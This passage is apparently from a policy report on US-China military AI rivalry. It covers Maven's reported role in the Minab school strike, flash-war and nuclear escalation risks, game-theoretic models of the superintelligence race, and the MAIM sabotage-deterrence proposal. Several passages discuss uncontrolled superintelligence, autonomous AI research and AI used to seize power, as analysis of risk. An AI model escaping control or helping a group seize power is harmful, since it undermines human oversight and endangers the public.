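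*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of public requests for proposals that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024, and finds that the PLA was seeking AI to help command forces, fuse intelligence and find targets in every domain of warfare. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists drone swarms, ship tracking, cyber defence and tools for making deepfakes among the projects. The PLA also displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025.

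A request for proposals shows what an army wants, which may be very different from what it has. Machines displayed in a parade exist but may not work in battle. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, so outsiders know much less about how its AI would perform than about American systems. The documents also leave out secret programmes, which may be the most important.

### Are the two sides reacting to each other?

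The United States and China each cite the other in explaining their military plans. Replicator's stated purpose was to counter China. In its 2019 defence white paper, China blamed the United States for intensifying military competition, predicted "intelligent warfare" and admitted that the PLA was far behind the leading armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes the aim of China's military modernisation as a force that can compete with the American one.

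Research on one side's plans is also used to justify the other's. CSET concludes from the Chinese documents that American forces should experiment and buy faster. The documents also show the PLA seeking American-designed chips and using language models trained on such chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick present this as a reason for tighter export controls.

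But both countries have other reasons to buy military AI. The war in Ukraine showed every army what cheap drones can do, and China would want better weapons for a war over Taiwan even if the Pentagon bought no AI. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, complains that the AI Action Plan of 2025 mentions China only twice.

In Richardson's terms, *k* and *l* are probably above zero, but nobody can say whether they are large enough for a runaway race. The jump in the American drone budget is consistent with one, but it started from a very small office's budget, and much of the money may never arrive. A stronger test would need several years of comparable spending figures for both countries, and China does not publish any.

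### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States has used AI in combat on a scale that China has not. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible targets. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. Klare reports that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. The Maven Smart System can also suggest which unit should attack a target and with what weapon. Anthropic's Claude became part of it in late 2024, so that officers could ask for lists of targets ranked by importance.

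On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, according to the White House.

Humans could still review targets at this speed. At ten minutes per target, 21 officers working eight-hour shifts could check 1,000 targets in a day. Whether they would find the errors depends on how good their information is and whether they have been told to look for errors.

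The speed did not win the war either. By July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz because of the danger. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

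### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, as Shalev reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Other death tolls range from 156 to more than 180. The missile was a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in that war, and Cooper said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack.

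The cause of the targeting error is also fairly clear. American records still listed the building as part of a military base, which it had once been. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that public information showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

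How much Maven contributed remains in dispute. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Pentagon investigators considered excessive reliance on Maven one of the causes, according to the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to the American television station KEYT, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November.

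These accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the school because of an old record, and an officer could have approved it with only the same record to check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it just copies what militaries already do. Militaries made terrible mistakes before AI, too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

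In 1991, China's armed forces watched American precision weapons destroy an Iraqi army with equipment similar to their own, and two years later China's leaders rewrote military strategy around high technology. A Chinese planner might conclude from the Iran war that the PLA urgently needs its own Maven, or that finding targets faster with AI isn't enough to win a war. The first conclusion seems more likely to affect budgets, because an officer who fears a thousand strikes in a day cannot count on the attacker having a poor strategy.

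### How AI could make a crisis more dangerous

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns of a "flash war" in which one side's automated systems respond to a perceived attack, the other side's respond to that, and the fighting escalates before people understand it. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. No one could impose such a pause on two armies, and Brundage sees little sign that governments have prepared hotlines for conflicts this fast.

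There has been no flash war so far. Maven shortened American planning against a much weaker enemy, which is different from facing an enemy with a similar system. The danger would grow if both sides let machines fire without human approval because they feared losing the battle while they waited.

The stakes are highest in nuclear warning and command. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet computer reported an American missile launch (World Economic Forum, 2018). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. An AI system might have reached the same conclusion, or it might have made an officer more confident that the attack was real.

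American policy is to keep a person in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on that principle in 2024. Minab shows why this may not be enough. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes how decisions can in effect pass to a machine if people routinely accept its advice. A president with ten minutes to decide would have even less chance than a targeting officer to question that advice. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker nuclear state might automate launches on purpose if it feared losing the ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this reason.

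Uncertainty about who is ahead could also lead to war. If both governments believe their AI is better, both may expect to win and refuse to back down. A secret cyberattack makes this worse, because a country may enter a crisis without knowing that its systems no longer work properly. But uncertainty can also encourage caution. James Fearon argues that a general who suspects hackers have reached the army's computers will be less confident about starting any complicated operation.

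In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discuss three ways AI might remove a country's "second strike", its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. AI might find all of that country's submarines and mobile missiles at once, disable the networks that command them, or make missile defence much better. A government that believed, even wrongly, that its weapons were about to become vulnerable might use them early in a crisis.

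### Fearon's reply

Fearon argues in his chapter of the Perry World House volume that even a superintelligence would probably not undo nuclear deterrence, because an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear forces at once. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To be 90 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent for each launcher, and it could not rehearse the attack under real conditions.

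One new kind of sensor could expose all the launchers, so their chances of survival might not be independent. Fearon answers that the defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random or hide more of them. If submarines could be tracked throughout the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake and the United States could put them in Lake Superior. Commanders can disconnect crucial computers from outside networks and send orders with printed random codes. Even against a perfect missile shield, a country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs.

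North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Nuclear weapons would likewise still protect the United States or China if AI gave the other an enormous economic lead. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, concludes that if advanced AI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world, but if AI breaks deterrence, the race is a grave danger whoever wins.

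Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors can detect them. On Jervis's reasoning, that would ease the security dilemma. Fearon makes an exception for the opening of a war over Taiwan, where better targeting could help China hit American bases that are already vulnerable to its missiles.

Fearon's argument is strongest against a planned first strike. Sensors and interceptors take years to build, even if AI designs them, and a rival could notice many of them in advance. But the countermeasures also take years, and some, such as hiding nuclear bombs in a rival's cities, would frighten the rival if it discovered them and would not make deterrence seem more stable. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers, and thinks the greater risk is that two governments in a severe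 crisis would each fear that the other was about to strike.

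## Is racing rational? Game models from 2013 to 2026

A common argument for racing to superintelligence is that if one country doesn't build it, its rival will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Since 2013 researchers have built mathematical models to find out when the race is one. The answer depends mostly on how much the winner gains, how much faster a country can move by cutting safety, and how bad it would be to lose control of the AI.

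### Cutting safety to go faster

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

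A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), and no team then wants to change its choice. If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

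Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

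Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to keep some chance of winning. If all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and cuts safety just enough that the runner-up cannot catch up. With *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3. AI companies learn much about one another from public tests, so the bottom row is probably the most realistic. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when teams are not very hostile and capability counts for little.

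Emery-Xu, Park and Trager returned to the subject in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites their paper as evidence that changing what rivals know can also promote cooperation.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army, even one with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this assumption and argues that it makes racing self-defeating. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would also be more dangerous than losing control of any weaker system. And the system would give its owner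 a decisive lead only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it.

Even if the system stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end it in the United States.

The United States gets no lasting lead if China can steal its research, but security good enough to prevent the theft would give China more reason to attack.

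Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above about 11 percent. This threshold is very low because of the choice of 10 and 2, which are not measured values. A government that valued racing alone at 11 instead of 2 would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

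### When the prize outweighs the risk

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of RAND, expressed this disagreement as a formula. Two countries each choose steady or accelerated development of AGI, and exactly one develops it first. The winner receives *A* and the other country *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. A country that stays steady while the other accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled AI or new weapons of mass destruction.

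If both stay steady, each can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. It therefore gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, it is a trust game. With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. Both countries race if *c* is 1, while joint restraint becomes possible if *c* is 3.

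The model may overstate how hard restraint is, because it assumes that acceleration by one country exposes both to the full danger, even if the steady country wins. Holding back while a rival accelerates therefore does nothing to reduce the danger, and in the model a country always responds to acceleration by accelerating too.

In a second version, the countries invest round after round until AGI arrives, and they earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let *p* be the probability that a round passes without AGI, and let *d* be how much more a country earns in such a round by staying steady than by accelerating, if its rival stays steady. Joint restraint can last if

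*d* > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*]

In the example with *c* = 1, the second bracket is 0.8. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, *d* only has to exceed 0.09, but if the chance is 50 percent, *d* has to exceed 0.8. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore harder to escape when AGI seems close. But *d* may well be negative, because companies usually earn more by releasing a better model sooner. In that case, ordinary profits add to the pressure to race.

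Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can deter racing if AGI is far enough away and both countries are better off in the meantime if both show restraint than if both race. The threat also requires a way to tell whether the rival is keeping its promise, so they recommend sharing information and verifying commitments.

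This result is compatible with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. Inspectors remove a reason to race when they confirm that a rival has paused, but they may create another if they also reveal that the rival is only weeks behind. Ideally, an inspection system would show whether a country is training a forbidden model without showing how good its permitted models are.

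### Four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. Two states each choose to pause or race. The result depends on four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely.
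- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states, which each get −*C*.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how little a lead or a burst of speed settles the result.

If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp is the exponential function. The safety level is 1 for a state that pauses and *s* = 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing also increases a state's speed by *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If a state would win with probability *P* when both make the same choice, racing while its rival pauses raises that probability to *P*/[*P* + (1 − *P*)exp(−*B*)].

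Comparing the expected payoffs gives two thresholds for each state. It answers a pause with a pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

and it pauses even though its rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

Depending on where *C* lies, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
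| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

In this model, a mutual pause still ends with one state building superintelligence, but with full precautions. The pause is closer to slow, careful development than to the ban campaigners have asked for.

### A worked example

This example simplifies the model and does not appear in the paper. Two equal states each value their own safe win at 1, the other's safe win at 1 − *W* and a catastrophe at −*C*. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while a state that pauses never causes one. If only one state races, it wins 80 percent of the time. In the first case, *W* = 1, so each state places no value on the other's safe win.

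1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5.
2. A state that races alone gets 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.68 − 0.12*C*.
3. A state that pauses alone gets 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.15*C* = 0.2 − 0.12*C*.
4. If both race, each gets 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* = 0.425 − 0.15*C*.

When the rival pauses, pausing is better if 0.5 > 0.68 − 0.12*C*, which means *C* > 1.5. When the rival races, pausing is better if 0.2 − 0.12*C* > 0.425 − 0.15*C*, which means *C* > 7.5. So regardless of what the rival does, racing is better if *C* is below 1.5 and pausing is better if it is above 7.5. Between those values, the states are in a trust game, where each does better by matching the other's choice.

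The second threshold is much higher because a state can do little about the danger once its rival is racing. Pausing then cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 percent, whereas pausing when the rival has also paused cuts it from 12 percent to zero.

If *W* is 0.5, losing safely is worth 0.5. The four payoffs become 0.75, 0.78 − 0.12*C*, 0.54 − 0.12*C* and 0.6375 − 0.15*C*. The thresholds fall to 0.25 and 3.25 because a state with less to fear from losing has less reason to take risks.

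With *W* = 1, *C* is the drop from losing to catastrophe divided by the drop from winning to losing, so if *C* is 4, the first drop is four times as large as the second. People have disagreed about this comparison before. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues recall, implies a *C* below zero. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

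In the trust game, a higher *C* also means that a state needs less trust in its rival to pause. At *C* = 2 it should pause only if it is at least 73 percent sure that its rival will pause too, while at *C* = 4 it needs to be only 26 percent sure.

The result changes if one state has a lead. Suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and the laggard could raise its chance from 20 to 50 percent by racing alone. With *W* = 1, both race if *C* is below 2.4. Between 2.4 and 3, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader has more to lose from a catastrophe and the laggard has more to gain from speed. Above 3, both pause, and neither has to trust the other. Americans who fear that China would exploit an American pause are describing the middle case. It covers only a narrow range of *C* in this example, but a larger lead widens it.

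### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Small changes in the numbers move the thresholds a long way. In each row below, the two states are equal and everything not mentioned stays as in the first row:

| Assumption | Racing always pays if *C* is below | Pausing always pays if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, 15% risk, lone racer wins 80% of the time | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| *W* = 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
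| Risk of 5% | 6.5 | 27.5 |
| Risk of 30% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Lone racer wins two thirds of the time | 0.67 | 1.83 |

The 15 percent figure has weak support. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys of AI researchers, in which the typical estimate for human extinction was about 5 percent and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. But these surveys measured opinions about how dangerous advanced AI is in general, while the model depends on how much danger racing adds. If careful development carried a 10 percent risk, racing would add only 5 percentage points, and the case for a pause would be much weaker.

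Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, which would raise the *C* they act on. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and consists of open letters, American opinion polls and new safety institutes, mainly in Western countries. Little can be inferred from it about Beijing. It may also not be enough for only one government to change its mind. If one government acts as though *C* were 1 and an equal rival as though it were 4, the first races regardless, and the second then races too.

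The models also treat each country as a single player. Roussel and colleagues admit that American presidents face an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer one that comes after they leave office. A government that wants to pause would also have to restrain several companies that are racing one another. In the Armstrong model, increasing the number of bitter rivals from two to five raises the risk from zero to 60 percent when nobody knows anyone's capability.

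The race may not have a finish line. Roussel and colleagues end the game when one state builds superintelligence, but the loser might go on to build its own, with its own risk of catastrophe. Under the usual theory of investment, people should wait when an outcome is very uncertain, yet both the United States and China are speeding up. Tan tries to explain this in *The Suicide Region* with a model in which each side fears that the other will move first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes a series of games and finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

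Finally, real governments have more than two options. They can slow down a little, test more, or restrict only the most dangerous research. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. In the models' terms, such defences would lower *W*, because a country that can protect itself loses less if its rival wins the race. They would be useful whether or not the rival could be trusted.

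### Would the winner stay on top?

*W* is close to 1 only if winning gives lasting dominance. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that it does. They suggest thinking of AI progress as a series of levels, in which case being first would matter much less than being far ahead. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29.

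Several things make it hard to get far ahead. A follower can distil the leader's models or steal them. On a security scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means a company can keep out the best-resourced state hackers, most observers put AI companies at 2 or 3. Reaching 4 or 5 would take more than a few months. Military power also requires large numbers of drones and other weapons, which even a highly capable AI can't manufacture quickly. A rival that saw itself falling behind might also try to sabotage the leader.

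The main objection comes from the dominance doctrine, the view that self-improving AI will turn a small lead into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the leader would be most likely to lose control of its AI in that case, and then no country would dominate. This lowers the value of winning, but coming second would still be dangerous, because a rival that did keep control could dominate the loser.

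They summarise their whole argument by changing one payoff at a time:

| | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting lasting dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas and the last is a trust game. The paper says that racing stops being the dominant choice in the third row. But a country in that row still never does worse by racing, since it gets 3 either way if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Holding back is the better response to a rival's restraint only in the last row, so the argument depends on how much the two countries could gain by cooperating.

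### The case for racing and the replies

A good case for racing can acknowledge the dangers. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A Chinese superintelligence, in this example, would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it should build first.

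This argument treats the 20 percent as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely, and that American restraint, together with an agreement or a credible threat, makes it less likely. If restraint brought the 20 percent below 10 percent, the same calculation would favour waiting. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. There is little evidence that Beijing has made superintelligence an urgent goal, so such certainty would be hard to justify now. But a government that waits for firm evidence may get it too late, and the reply is much weaker if no one can verify what China is doing.

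Supporters of racing also say that it could make AI safer. They argue that researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI by studying it, and that better models can do some of the safety research themselves, so a slowdown would delay safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Competition also pulls people and chips away from safety work, and a test that finds a model dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the company from stopping. They are right unless spending on safety grows as fast as the models improve, which is unlikely in a race.

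Better control methods would solve only part of the problem. A government or a small group could use an obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war. People might also gradually hand over decisions to AI because anyone who refused would fall behind. Laws and treaties against these dangers take time to write, and faster computers do little to shorten that time.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for seeking a lead. He wrote that a country well ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead to work on safety when the most dangerous period comes, then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. The two-player example gives his argument some support, since the leader in it has more reason to pause than a player who is level with its rival.

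Rendall and colleagues object that, for the plan to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, persuade or force China to accept its terms, and still want to slow down at that point. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares about control problems. The best Chinese models are also only months behind, so the United States may not have much of a lead to use up by slowing down. Aschenbrenner's plan is a better argument for chip controls, which could widen the gap, than for cutting safety rules.

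Some scholars defend acceleration on other grounds. Sarah Kreps, in a chapter of the volume from Perry World House and RAND, argues that developing AGI faster could make the rivalry more stable. The volume's contributors disagree about whether the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than the race itself. If they are, a shorter wait could be safer. AGI could also cure diseases and make countries much richer, and every year of delay would postpone those benefits. That is a reason to build AGI soon, but not a reason to build it before China does.

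In almost all of these models, racing is rational for a government that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, or hardly worse than defeat. For a government that takes the danger seriously, it is rational mainly as a response to a rival that is already racing. The agreement among the critics of racing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dung co-wrote three of these papers and two co-authors of the moratorium paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The payoffs in all the models are assumptions that no experiment can check in advance.

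Rendall and colleagues suggest that each country share what it learns about controlling AI, even without an agreement, since neither gains if the other loses control. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

In the worked example, *W* = 1, *C* = 4, and shared research cuts the risk from a racer's victory from 15 to 5 percent. If the two countries were going to race anyway, sharing makes them much safer. But it also makes racing the better choice for each country whatever the other does, because *C* is below the new threshold of 6.5. Two countries that might have trusted each other enough to pause, with no risk of catastrophe in the model, would race instead and accept a risk of 5 percent. Sharing is still safer if the chance of a mutual pause without it is below about two thirds, because the expected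 risk without sharing is then above 5 percent.

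## 2025 and 2026: deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In most models of the race, a country that fears its rival can only race or hold back, but a real government could also try to sabotage the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that fear of such sabotage could deter both the United States and China from bidding for dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

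Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt had led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. Their critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work, and some would rather reassure a rival than threaten it.

### How the threat is supposed to work

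The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons fast enough to overpower everyone else, perhaps even countries with nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the AI instead, its rivals would suffer too.
2. Rivals can disable the project. Frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and the chips come through a fragile supply chain.
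3. Each government knows this, and expects sabotage if it tries to dominate the other.
4. Since the attempt would probably fail, neither government makes it.

The clearest trigger for sabotage would be what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, define this as fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. They think it is both the most likely route to a sudden, overwhelming lead and a likely way to lose control of AI.

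A state would respond in stages, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally threatening targets unrelated to AI. The early stages would give the rival a chance to back down. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow inspections. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so well that sabotage became impossible.

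Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, and deny that they are calling for attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will prevent a dangerous bid for some years, until governments can check on each other more reliably.

The strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft and building safeguards into them. Competitiveness means strengthening the United States through measures such as making AI chips at home in case it loses access to Taiwan's.

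These parts conflict in some ways with MAIM. Laboratories would need enough security to keep out criminals, but not enough to keep out Chinese intelligence. One defender of the proposal counts the theft of a model as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. An American company is unlikely to accept leaving its most valuable product easy for China to steal.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

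*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for why nuclear deterrence holds. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys all of the enemy's weapons, *I* the cost of the strike and *D* the damage from retaliation. Striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

[*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize has to exceed about 12 when π is 90 percent, but 10,000 when π is 1 percent. Submarines and mobile launchers keep π very low, so no prize is large enough.

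The paper argues that this logic fails in a race to AGI, because the loser would have no way to strike back afterwards. James Fearon's case for the durability of nuclear deterrence suggests otherwise. But a government that believes it would be helpless has to act before its rival succeeds, and that makes deterrence much harder. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compared the two kinds of deterrence in detail. The main differences are these:

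| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat is | Destruction of the attacker's country | Delay or loss of an AI project, with worse to follow |
| When a state acts | After an attack | Before the rival succeeds |
| Can it see the trigger? | Yes, missiles in flight are visible | Often not, since research advances in small steps inside companies |
| Would the threat work? | Almost certainly, since enough weapons survive | Perhaps, but the rival can rebuild or move its data centres |
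| Does the rival believe it? | Yes, both sides have understood it for decades | Doubtful, since sabotage could start a war |

Hendrycks and Khoja call such comparisons unhelpful. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so a state doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't have to know who sabotaged its project, since the prospect of losing it deters either way. They instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

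They are right about retaliation and attribution, but the Iranian example also shows the difficulty, because the United States and China, unlike Iran, could both answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

### Would sabotage deter anyone?

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a country which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well go ahead.

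Suppose a government gains 100 from achieving dominance and loses 10 from a failed attempt. The attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 91 percent chance of stopping it. If the rival also threatens wider attacks that would raise the loss from failure to 100, a 50 percent chance is enough to deter the attempt, but the threat then includes something close to war.

A 91 percent chance looks out of reach. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would usually delay a project without ending it, because engineers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued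 more slowly. He admits that this is a small sample.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to go ahead. That government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, everyone would know what it intended. These benefits are real, but they would do more to slow a race than to prevent one.

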